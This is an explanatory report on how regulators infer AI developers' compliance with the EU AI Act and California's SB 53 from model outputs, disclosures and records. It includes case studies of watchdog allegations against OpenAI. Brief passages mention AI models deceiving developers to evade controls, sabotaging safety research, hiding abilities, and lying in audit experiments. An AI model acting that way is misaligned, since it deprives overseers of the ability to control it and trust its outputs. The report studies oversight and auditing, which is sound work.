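# How regulators infer AI developers' compliance from observed model outputs

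## What the rules require and what regulators can see

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which write, program, answer questions and increasingly carry out tasks by themselves. The European Union and several American states now have laws aimed at these companies, and the largest companies have also published their own safety commitments. Regulators and auditors have to judge, usually from outside the company, whether it follows the law and keeps those commitments.

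The developer knows which tests it ran before release, what they found, who approved the release and why. The regulator sees the model's answers, the company's published documents and an occasional incident, and has to infer from these what the developer did.

Suppose a company has promised to test every new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and to add safeguards if it has that ability. After release, an official asks the model a few dozen questions about making such weapons, and it refuses to answer any of them. The official can't tell from these refusals what the company did before release. It may have run its tests and built the safeguards, or it may have skipped the tests and released a model that ordinary training happened to make cautious. If the model had answered, that would have been awkward for the company but wouldn't have settled much either, since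 the tests may have taken place and missed something, or the safeguard may work most of the time and have failed here.

### Three kinds of duty

How much a model's outputs reveal about compliance depends on what the rule requires. Some rules govern how a model, or a product built on it, must behave. For example, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act to add a ban to its list of prohibited practices. *Digital Omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, describes a ban on marketing or using AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent, or material depicting child sexual abuse. The ban applies from 2 December 2026. If a system produces such an image on request, the output provides most of the evidence needed to show a violation.

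Other duties concern the developer's internal work. The AI Act requires developers of the riskiest models to carry out and document adversarial testing, which means deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave. Documenting a test does not change the model's answers, so regulators cannot tell from those answers whether the developer documented it.

The remaining duties concern what the developer must publish. The same Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of the content it used for training. Anyone can check whether the summary exists, but checking its accuracy is much harder because the training data are on the company's own servers.

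These kinds of requirement overlap in practice. According to *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP, signatories of the EU's code agree to put in place "appropriate and proportionate" technical safeguards against outputs that infringe copyright. That is a duty to install something, but its purpose is to change how the model behaves. If a model reproduces a page of a novel, a regulator has good reason to ask about the safeguards, but the output doesn't prove that they were inadequate, since proportionate safeguards can let some text through.

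### The European Union's rules

The AI Act puts duties on general-purpose models in two layers. The lower one covers every "provider", the Act's word for a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. The consolidated wording in the European Commission's *Article 53* contains four duties:

- Keep technical documentation, including the training and testing process and the results of evaluations, ready for the AI Office on request.
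- Give businesses that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits.
- Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
- Publish the training-content summary, on a template from the AI Office.

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these models. Developers who release a model's parameters and other specified details under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model belongs to the upper layer.

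That upper layer covers models "with systemic risk", which roughly means a risk that comes from a model's most advanced capabilities and could do serious harm across the EU market. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff from the model-evaluation organisation METR, puts the legal trigger, known as a compute threshold, at 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training, unless the AI Office grants a waiver. The Future of Life Institute's copy of *Article 55* lists what providers of these models must do on top of the Article 53 duties: evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. All four duties describe work by the company, and none limits what the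 model may output. The duty to mitigate comes closest, because a measure that never works can hardly count as mitigation.

Articles this general don't make clear to a company how much testing is enough. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice provides more detail in three chapters. According to the European Commission, all providers can use the transparency and copyright chapters to demonstrate compliance with Article 53, while the safety and security chapter is for the few providers subject to Article 55. Kodama and Chen report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are among the signatories of the safety chapter, and that Meta declined to sign. A company that doesn't sign must show compliance by some other adequate means, and the Commission warns in its guidelines that such a company may receive more requests for information and model access.

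Signatories of the safety chapter take on ten commitments, which are listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. The first is to create, implement and update a safety framework, a document in which the developer states which risks it tests for and which safeguards each test result triggers. Signatories also promise to decide whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable before going ahead with it, and to send the AI Office a Model Report on the model and its risks before placing it on the market. They publish only summarised versions of the framework and Model Reports, and only "as necessary", so the AI Office reads a good deal that the public doesn't.

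Kodama and Chen describe two further provisions of the Code that produce evidence. A company should bring in independent external evaluators for each new frontier model, unless the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The recommended minimum is twenty business days of access before release. The Code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as theft of the model's weights (its trained numerical parameters), ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

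The Code's statement of objectives states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. In principle, a regulator could find that a signatory followed every measure in the Code and still breached Article 55.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026 (National Law Review, *California Enacts SB 53*, 2025). The full text is in AGORA, a public archive of AI laws and policies (*California Senate Bill 53*, 2025). The act covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

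A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. It must describe, among other things, how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what it does when a model reaches one, how it uses outside assessors, how it secures unreleased weights, and how it handles risks from using its own models internally. Each new model must also come with a transparency report. For large developers, this report includes summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent of third-party involvement. A system card, the report developers customarily publish with a model to describe its test results and safeguards, meets the requirement if it contains the necessary information.

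Developers report some information to the state that the public never sees. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of the risks from using their models internally, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours to a suitable authority if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, if the deception shows materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

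The act also forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and its management. For large frontier developers, the ban also covers statements about compliance with their own frameworks. Statements made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances are exempt, so proving that a statement was wrong is not enough to establish a violation.

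The definition of catastrophic risk requires a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident involving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or escape from control. It excludes risks from information that anyone can find in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model of this type. An alarming answer may therefore carry no legal weight if similar material is available elsewhere, such as in a library, so testers have to check other sources as well as the model's output.

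California's regulators see less than Europe's. Under SB 53, a company may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the unredacted information for five years. Only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalties, though employees who suffer retaliation for reporting a danger or a violation can bring their own cases. SB 53 itself gives officials no power to demand a company's internal records or test its model before a case begins, so the Attorney General depends on the reports, on powers under other laws, and on employees who come forward. The act protects staff responsible for critical safety risks when they report a violation to the Attorney General, and Kodama and Chen point out that an older provision of California's Labor Code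 protects other California-based employees who do the same.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Kodama and Chen, it differs from California's SB 53 mainly in requiring developers to report incidents within 72 hours rather than 15 days and to write more detailed frameworks. Illinois' SB 315 provides for audits of developers. An earlier draft of SB 53 would also have required annual third-party audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. These would have started in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow, but the enacted text doesn't require them.

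### When a company's own framework binds it

SB 53 has the clearest rule. A large developer that fails to comply with its own framework violates the law and can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million. The Attorney General does not have to show that anyone was harmed. For example, if a developer promises in its framework to get an outside review of every new model, releasing one without that review is a violation even if the model proves harmless.

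However, the company writes its own framework and can change it. It has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version with a justification, so for up to a month the public may be reading a framework that no longer applies. A regulator must first establish which version was in force on the day in question. The act lists topics that the framework must cover but mostly leaves the company to decide what to promise under each, so a company that writes a vague framework has few specific commitments to break.

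The link is looser in Europe, where Article 55 doesn't mention frameworks and the commitment to implement one comes from the Code. A signatory that ignores its framework weakens its chosen way of demonstrating compliance, but the Commission would still have to connect the lapse to a duty in the Act. If the RAISE Act is as close to SB 53 as Kodama and Chen describe, developers in New York should be bound to a more detailed text from 2027.

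### The EU's powers, in order

The duties in Articles 53 and 55 began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission confirms that its powers to enforce them began a year later, on 2 August 2026. That is the Act's general start date. The amended timetable in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* starts most of the penalties chapter early but excludes Article 101, which covers fines for providers of general-purpose AI models. It sets no early date for Articles 91, 92 and 93 either, so all four articles began to apply on the general date.

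During the year in between, the AI Office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with providers. It still prefers to try these talks first and reserves its formal powers for cases where talking isn't enough.

The first formal step is a request for information. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission may demand the documentation that a provider keeps under Articles 53 and 55, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The Commission must state in the request its legal basis and purpose, what the provider must supply and by when, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading replies. The AI Office sent its first requests on 29 August 2026, according to a law-firm article on Mondaq.

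The European Commission's text of *Article 92* also allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself on two grounds. The AI Office may do so to assess compliance, but only if the information from Article 91 is insufficient. It may also do so, without that precondition, to investigate systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the Act's panel of scientific experts. The Commission may appoint independent experts and may ask for access through an API (the interface through which outside software sends a model inputs and receives its outputs) or by further technical means, including source code.

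The Commission can then request corrective measures. The European Commission's *Article 93* page lists three kinds. The Commission may ask a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54 (the latter requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it). It may ask for measures to reduce a systemic risk, but only where an Article 92 evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It may also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Somewhat oddly, the first kind omits Article 55, so a request to reduce a systemic risk must rest on an examination of the model and can't be based only on a gap in the paperwork. If the provider offers commitments in talks before the request, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

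The last step is a fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's text of *Article 101* requires a finding that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and it gives four grounds: infringing the Act, failing to answer an information request properly, failing to carry out a requested measure, and refusing access for an evaluation. The provider first receives the preliminary findings and a chance to respond. The steps escalate, but as the article is worded, the Commission can fine a provider for infringement without first evaluating the model or requesting measures. Three of the four grounds concern how the provider dealt with the regulator, which is far easier to prove than what happened during training because the regulator was directly involved.

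### What each kind of evidence can reach

Output evidence is what an observer can learn from a model's answers and actions in a test, in ordinary use or in an incident. Examiners who set out to gather it usually run a black-box test, such as an evaluation through an ordinary API, in which they send inputs and see only the outputs. Disclosure is what a developer publishes or reports about its models and practices, voluntarily or because the law requires it. It includes system cards, frameworks, incident reports and written replies to the AI Office.

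Process evidence consists of records, interviews and inspections that show what the developer did. If a company sends a letter stating that it tested a model in March and attaches the test logs from that month, the letter is disclosure and the logs are process evidence. Regulators usually need inside access to get process evidence, meaning access to weights, code, logs, staff or internal systems beyond the model's outputs.

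In the table, evidence bears directly on a duty when it shows what the duty is about. It bears indirectly when the regulator needs a further assumption to connect the evidence to the duty, as the official in the opening example did. Publication duties have two rows because a developer can publish a document that is false.

| Kind of duty | Example | Direct evidence | Indirect evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
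| How a model or system must behave | EU ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images | Output evidence, from black-box tests or ordinary use | Disclosure, such as the developer's own test results; process evidence, such as records of how it built its filters |
| What the developer must do internally | Adversarial testing under Article 55; following its own framework under SB 53 | Process evidence, such as test logs, approval records and staff interviews; output evidence only where the framework promises a particular behaviour | Other output evidence; disclosure in which the developer describes its own conduct |
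| What the developer must publish: does the document exist and cover the required topics? | Training-content summary under Article 53; transparency report under SB 53 | The disclosure itself | Output evidence that a new model is in use, and so that a report is due |
| What the developer must publish: is the document true? | SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements | Process evidence compared with the disclosure; output evidence where the statement is about the model's behaviour | Output evidence where the statement is about the company's conduct |

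## Turning a legal duty into a claim that evidence can test

Before an investigator can check whether a company "mitigates systemic risks", she has to rewrite the duty as a claim that could turn out to be false, specifying the model, the period and what would count as a failure. Then she lists what she would expect to observe if the company had met the duty, and what she would expect if it had breached it. She drops any observation she would expect equally in both cases, however alarming or reassuring it looks, because it can't help her tell whether the company complied.

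### Writing the claim

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) sets out what a testable claim must contain. The paper is about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, but its definition suits claims about developers just as well. Before anyone reaches a verdict, whoever writes the claim has to specify the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle the matter and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. Otherwise, the investigator could adjust the claim to fit the findings.

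The paper's example is a firm whose agent sends emails. The firm states that "a person approves every external email", without specifying a period, a policy or any records. Zhao and colleagues rewrite this to say that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March complied with version 3 of a policy that requires a signed-in person to approve the recipient and the attachment beforehand. Three separate systems keep the relevant records: the agent itself, the server that issues approvals and the gateway that all outgoing mail must pass through.

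For one email, the gateway recorded a delivery but the approval server's complete log contains no matching approval, which contradicts the claim for the whole month. A second email also has no matching approval, but the firm has lost the server's log for that hour, and the approval may have been recorded there. Zhao and colleagues call this email undecidable. To support the claim, an auditor would need a complete record of the emails the agent sent and a valid approval for each. The agent's own log can't provide this, even with a digital signature, because a signature protects existing entries but doesn't reveal emails that were never logged. Zhao and colleagues invented the firm's records for teaching and have not tested the method.

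### A duty about behaviour

The EU's ban on systems that generate intimate images without consent is harder to test than it may seem because it has several parts. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, the ban covers systems intended for this purpose, such as "nudifier" apps. It also covers other systems if such images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the provider has not implemented reasonable and adequate safety measures.

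For a nudifier app, the company's own advertising may be enough to prove most of the case. For a general image generator, an investigator might write this claim: "Between 7 and 11 December 2026, version 4 of the generator, as offered to users in the EU, repeatedly produced intimate images of real adults without their consent in response to ordinary requests, and the provider had no adequate measures to prevent this."

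If the claim is true, plainly worded requests should succeed on different days and from different accounts, and small changes in wording should make little difference. If it is false, the system should refuse nearly all such requests, and the occasional success should require an elaborate trick that soon stops working.

A single image circulating online is much weaker evidence, since it may come from another product or from someone who worked hard to get around the filters. The provider's terms of use are almost no evidence here, because nearly every company forbids such images in its terms, whether or not it enforces them.

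The investigator may also need evidence beyond the outputs to judge whether the provider took "adequate measures". If ordinary requests succeed every time, she can reasonably infer that the measures are inadequate. But if one request in fifty succeeds, she needs to know what the provider built, what it knew about the gaps and how quickly it closed them.

### A duty about internal process

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own safety framework. Suppose a company promises in version 3 of its framework to obtain an independent review of every new model before release, and then releases a model on 4 May. The claim to test is that the company obtained an independent review of this model, as version 3 required, before releasing it on 4 May.

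| Observation | If the review took place in time | If it did not | Worth collecting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model refuses dangerous requests | Likely | Likely, since the company may have trained it to be cautious anyway | No |
| The transparency report names an outside reviewer | Very likely | Possible, if the review came late or covered an older model | Somewhat |
| The reviewer supplies a report dated before 4 May | Very likely | Unlikely | Yes |
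| Access logs show the reviewer using the model in April | Very likely | Unlikely, unless the reviewer began but didn't finish | Yes |
| An employee reports that the launch went ahead without a review | Unlikely | Fairly likely | Yes |

The refusals can be excluded immediately, although they are the easiest evidence to observe. The absence of a named reviewer in the report would be stronger evidence than the presence of one. A missing record is informative only if someone would have written and kept it had the event happened. SB 53 requires large developers to state the extent of third-party involvement, so a company that had paid for a review would have good reason to mention it.

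### How far evidence should move an investigator

The words "likely" and "unlikely" in the table can become numbers. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how much more probable it is if the developer breached the rule than if it complied. Bayes' rule combines this ratio with the prior, the probability that the investigator gave to a breach before seeing the evidence:

odds of breach after the evidence = odds of breach before × likelihood ratio

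The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the investigator starts with a 10 per cent probability of breach, and then learns that the reviewer has no record of receiving the model before release. She thinks the record would be missing in 60 per cent of breaches and in 5 per cent of compliant cases, where somebody has mislaid the paperwork. Out of 1,000 such companies, 100 would be in breach, and 60 of these would have missing records. Of the 900 compliant companies, 45 would too. So 60 of the 105 companies with missing records are in breach, and the probability rises from 10 to about 57 per cent. The likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 5, or 12.

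Now suppose she learns instead that the company refuses to publish the reviewer's full report. She would expect a refusal in 90 per cent of breaches, but this is only weak evidence of a breach because she would also expect one in 80 per cent of compliant cases, since companies guard their trade secrets. This time 90 companies in breach and 720 compliant ones would refuse, so the probability of a breach rises only from 10 per cent to about 11 per cent.

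The company would publish the full report in 10 per cent of breaches and 20 per cent of compliant cases, so seeing it published lowers the probability of breach from 10 to about 5 per cent. Publication is therefore fairly reassuring, even though a refusal to publish is almost no evidence of a breach.

The result also depends heavily on the prior. With the same likelihood ratio of 12, an investigator who starts at 1 per cent ends at about 11 per cent, and one who starts at 30 per cent ends at about 84 per cent. The Commission's enforcement powers date only from August 2026, so European regulators have few past cases from which to estimate a prior or a ratio, and both rest mostly on judgement. If investigators write both numbers down, their colleagues can at least see which one they disagree with. Regulators decide separately how high the probability must be before they act.

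Investigators may multiply likelihood ratios only if the pieces of evidence are independent of each other both when the company has breached its duty and when it has complied. Two such pieces, each with a ratio of 12, would raise the probability of a breach from 10 to 94 per cent. But if a system card and a letter to the regulator both repeat the same internal spreadsheet, the letter adds little evidence.

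### An audit as a hypothesis test

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, propose treating an AI audit as a statistical hypothesis test. They express the requirement as a function *g*, defined so that a system *f* complies when *g*(*f*) is zero or less. For example, if a rule requires a hiring tool to select men and women at rates within 5 percentage points of each other, *g*(*f*) is the actual gap minus 5 points.

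The auditor chooses a starting presumption, which statisticians call the null hypothesis, and keeps it unless the evidence is strong enough to reject it. She also needs a rule for turning evidence into a decision, a tolerance for error, and assumptions about how the system produced the evidence, such as which population the test cases represent.

Two rates measure the audit's accuracy. The true positive rate is the share of non-compliant systems that it catches, and the false positive rate is the share of compliant systems that it wrongly fails. Cen and Alur describe the standard approach of capping the false positive rate and then looking for the decision rule that catches the most violations. Dividing the true positive rate by the false positive rate gives the likelihood ratio of an adverse result, so an audit with rates of 60 and 5 per cent has a ratio of 12. With the 10 per cent prior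 used above, a company that fails this audit has a 57 per cent chance of being in breach, not the 95 per cent chance that a reader might infer from the 5 per cent false positive rate.

In Cen and Alur's account, the choice of null hypothesis corresponds to a legal presumption and determines who bears the burden of proof. If the auditor presumes compliance, the company gains nothing by handing over data, because the presumption holds when evidence is weak. If the auditor presumes non-compliance, the company has to supply enough evidence to change her mind.

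The main example is New York City's Local Law 144, which requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools. The city's rules call for enough data to make the audit "statistically significant" but don't specify the null hypothesis. A statistically significant result can reject a null hypothesis but can't confirm one. So an auditor whose null hypothesis is that the tool is fair could keep collecting data on a fair tool without ever meeting the requirement.

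The same problem arises when an examiner searches for failures. One failure proves that a system isn't robust, but passing a targeted set of tests doesn't prove that it is. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) proposes running two opposed tests. One starts from the assumption that the system has no failures, and the other from the assumption that the auditor's search will eventually find one. A pass then requires evidence against the second assumption, rather than just a search that has found nothing so far.

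Presuming compliance protects companies from weak accusations, but it also makes well-founded ones harder to prove when the accused company holds the evidence. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, explain that claimants in American litigation must already have evidence to justify the access that would let them obtain it. Courts declined to compel disclosure in 21 of the 24 proceedings they examined in which parties had fought over the source code of TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA samples.

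European AI law uses both presumptions. The Commission must establish an infringement before it fines anyone, but developers outside the Code of Practice must show their own compliance.

### How much access a claim needs

Cen and Alur argue that once the auditor has fixed the hypothesis, the tolerance and the assumptions, the access she needs depends on a statistical question, namely what information would let her reject the null hypothesis when it is false. They compare access to the training data, the training procedure, the untrained architecture and the finished model. Different models can come out of the same data, procedure or architecture, so only access to the finished model can establish how the released system behaves.

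Cen and Alur conclude that an auditor should always get at least black-box access. It lets her observe the system under examination directly and try situations that haven't yet arisen in use. She can also repeat the tests at little expense and reuse them after the developer changes the design, and the company doesn't have to reveal its code or data. For Local Law 144, Cen and Alur see no clear need for more access, because the law concerns differences in hiring outcomes.

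They also say that black-box tests can't show what a developer intended, why it made a design choice or whether it followed good practice. Such tests can't provide any evidence of whether the invented review on 4 May took place. In their notation, compliance is a property of the system *f*, but two companies could release identical systems after only one of them had obtained a review. Every answer would be equally probable in both cases, so the likelihood ratio would be exactly 1, however many questions were asked.

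Even for claims about behaviour, Cen and Alur assume that a model's answers in an audit match those in ordinary use. Goyal, Cen and Ho later dropped this assumption in the experiments for *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026). They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much of a model's internals each auditor could see, how many queries it received and how large it was. For estimating how differently a model treats two groups, more queries and larger auditors helped far more than access to the model's internals.

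The result changed when the simulated developer cheated by returning the model's answer to a different input. On a detection scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, auditors that saw only the yes-or-no answers stayed at about 0.5, whatever their size and however many queries they received. The model could plausibly have given each answer, so the outputs didn't separate honest developers from dishonest ones. The auditors did better when they could see the model's raw scores and internal layers.

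A third task was to detect lies by four language models. Auditors trained on 3,000 transcripts without access to internal layers scored 0.90 on average, slightly below the 0.92 of auditors with only 100 transcripts and one internal layer. Auditors with full access and all the data scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on, but averaged only 0.67 on new kinds. The models in the first two tasks were tiny classifiers, and the lies came from a benchmark, so the figures won't apply directly to a frontier developer. Still, they support matching the type of access to the claim being tested. A regulator who wants to measure an outcome may do better to ask for more queries, while one who suspects that the answers are false needs access to the model's internals.

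### When a company promises how its model will behave

Some developers publish a "model spec", a document that describes how they intend their models to behave. Chan (2026) explains in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* that signatories to the Code must include such a description in the Model Reports they send to the AI Office. It must cover the model's principles, how the model should rank conflicting instructions, which topics it should refuse, and its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a conversation).

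In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Chan argues that the evidence that models follow these documents is patchy. He divides it into "behavioural evidence", which comes from observing how models behave, and "process evidence", which comes from understanding what developers do to make them behave that way. A developer's report of how often its model lied in tests is behavioural evidence, while its description of who is responsible for honesty and what happens when the tests go badly is process evidence. Chan also counts published descriptions of safeguards as process evidence, but acknowledges that developers may not follow the processes they describe. A regulator should therefore treat these descriptions as disclosure until records or interviews confirm them.

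Some promises have no clear matching test. OpenAI's Model Spec says a model should act within an agreed scope of autonomy, which includes pausing for clarification or approval. Chan notes that the system card for GPT-5.3 Codex, a programming model, discusses actions that destroy data but doesn't clearly evaluate whether the model pauses when it should. Finding no failures in the card therefore wouldn't show whether OpenAI had kept that promise.

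OpenAI has since released a broader set of tests, which Guo and Wolfe (2026) describe in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*. The 596 prompts cover 225 clauses of the Model Spec, an average of fewer than three per clause. Compliance ranged from 72 per cent for GPT-4o to 89 per cent for GPT-5 Thinking, which also did the grading. The prompts cover text-only conversations in everyday situations. OpenAI uses separate internal tests for agentic tasks, so this release doesn't close the gap that Chan found in the Codex card. Guo and Wolfe also warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they haven't weighted the prompts by importance or by how often such situations arise. A score of 87 per cent therefore doesn't mean that 13 per cent of real conversations break the spec, and it can't settle a claim about any particular clause.

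Outsiders can run such tests too. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes that, at a minimum, a developer's model should consistently satisfy the developer's own specification when the developer's own models are the judges. A company would then find it awkward to blame the judge for a poor result.

It is also often unclear whether a violation is isolated or a sign of a systemic problem. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a chatbot handles ten million conversations a day. A fault that appears once in a million conversations will produce about ten bad answers a day, and one that appears once in a thousand will produce about ten thousand. In either case, somebody will soon post a screenshot. The screenshot proves that the fault exists, but its likelihood ratio is close to one, so it hardly helps to tell a rare fault from a common one. To do that, an investigator has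 to find out how often the fault recurs, under what conditions and why.

It can be impossible for outsiders to tell what caused a model's outputs. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok made frequent antisemitic comments, which Chan attributes to an unauthorised change to its system prompt. Poor training could have produced the same comments, and only the company's records would show who changed the prompt and which controls failed. Chan adds that xAI's risk management framework of 20 August 2025 described no measures against such changes. An investigator might therefore find a serious weakness in a company's controls but no commitment in its framework that the company had broken.

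Chan suggests that a developer's overall record could help separate isolated faults from systemic ones. He wants developers to compile their significant violations, recording how severe each was, how they investigated it, what they fixed and what they changed to prevent another. If the same cause turned up three times after a company had reported fixing it, an isolated fault would be a much less likely explanation.

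## Checking a developer's publications against its commitments

Outsiders without access to a company can compare its promises with what it later publishes. Under California's SB 53, this comparison can reveal a violation, because large developers must comply with their own safety frameworks. In 2026, a watchdog group twice used such a comparison to accuse OpenAI of breaking the law.

### The matching procedure

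The examiner works mainly from two documents, the framework and the system card, in five steps:

1. Save dated copies of the system card and of the framework in force on the day of release.
2. List each commitment in the framework with its trigger, meaning the event or test result that makes it apply.
3. Find the passages in the system card that bear on each commitment and on whether its trigger occurred.
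4. Mark each commitment as met, unmet or undeterminable.
5. Ask the developer about the unmet and undeterminable ones, and record its answers.

Dated copies of frameworks matter because companies rewrite them, sometimes in ways that are easy to miss. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that xAI committed in February 2025 to notify law enforcement "immediately" in some situations, but had changed this to "we may notify" by August. An examiner who checked a model released in March against the August text would miss the original commitment. SB 53 gives a company 30 days to publish a material change, so the examiner should look again a month after the release.

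Some companies have more than one framework. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 alongside its older Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI has had two frameworks since May 2026. The examiner has to establish which one the company adopted as its framework under the law.

An examiner has two things to check in a conditional commitment. If a company promises to restrict access to any model that passes a certain hacking test, the examiner needs to know whether the model passed and whether the company restricted access. If the model failed, the company didn't have to restrict access, and the examiner can mark the commitment as met, noting that the trigger didn't occur. Sentences containing "may" or "as appropriate" also belong on the list, but a company can often honour them by doing nothing.

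The three marks need strict definitions. "Met" means that the company has published an account of doing what it promised, though the examiner is still relying on the company's word. "Unmet" means that something the company promised to publish is missing, or that a published statement conflicts with the commitment. Everything else is "undeterminable", including most internal work that the card doesn't mention. For example, if a company promises that its safety committee will meet before each launch and the card doesn't mention a meeting, the committee may well have met anyway.

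### GPT-5.3-Codex and the disputed safeguards

OpenAI released its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged that this rating obliged OpenAI to add safeguards against misalignment. Misalignment here means a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group said OpenAI didn't appear to have added these safeguards before release.

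OpenAI's main defence was that its framework didn't require the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. Nolan describes the framework as requiring them for models with high cybersecurity risk, but OpenAI called the wording "ambiguous" and said the Midas Project had misread it. In the system card it released with the model, OpenAI said it needs the safeguards only for a model that combines high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work by itself for long stretches. It said GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown that ability.

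The table applies the procedure to this dispute. The safeguards have two rows because the mark depends on whose reading is correct.

| Commitment | Trigger | Published evidence | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate the model's cyber capability | Release of a new model | OpenAI rated it "high" | Met |
| Add misalignment safeguards, as the Midas Project reads the framework | High cyber capability | The Midas Project found no sign of them, and OpenAI replied that it didn't need them | Unmet |
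| Add misalignment safeguards, as OpenAI reads the framework | High cyber capability together with long-range autonomy | OpenAI found no long-range autonomy, using proxy tests and expert judgement | Undeterminable |

The last row is undeterminable because OpenAI acknowledges that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. It relies instead on tests it believes can serve as proxies and on internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project countered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. That is a good reason to ask for the test results, but a model can lead a benchmark and still fall below OpenAI's threshold. The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI couldn't definitively prove the newer model lacked autonomy. This would matter more if OpenAI bore the burden of proof, but in a penalty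 case the Attorney General would normally have to prove the violation.

The timing of OpenAI's explanation is a bigger problem for the company, because an explanation published with the model can't show how OpenAI understood its commitment when it approved the launch. OpenAI might have written the same paragraph whether it had always read the framework this way or somebody had noticed shortly before launch that the safeguards were missing. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, said that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him and that OpenAI had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release.

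The most useful questions for OpenAI are when anyone at the company first wrote down the narrower reading, whether the Safety Advisory Group applied it when it reviewed the model, and which proxy results would have counted as long-range autonomy. OpenAI could also say whether it had any of the disputed safeguards in place anyway.

If OpenAI's reading was reasonable but wrong, the company might still have broken the law. SB 53's good-faith exemption covers statements, such as OpenAI's claim to be "confident in our compliance", but not the duty to comply with the framework. How a court would treat ambiguous wording is an open question, and Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation of a company's own framework remains legally unclear.

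No authority is known to have ruled on the allegation. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny any investigation, a reply it would presumably give whether or not it was investigating.

### GPT-6 Astra and the missing risk tiers

The Midas Project's September allegation concerns a different document, the Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI published in May 2026. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes the framework as the policy document that SB 53 requires. In it, OpenAI committed to assessing each new model for four kinds of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI would assign the model a tier from one to three for each risk, and each tier would require particular safeguards.

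OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. According to Forlini, none of the three system cards mentions the tiers or has a section on any of the four risks. The Midas Project counts at least three violations.

OpenAI again said it was confident it complied with SB 53. It had published evaluations of these models under its older Preparedness Framework, including a cyber rating of "critical", the highest level, for Astra. It called the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements". An examiner who compared Astra's card only with the Preparedness Framework could easily have missed the problem.

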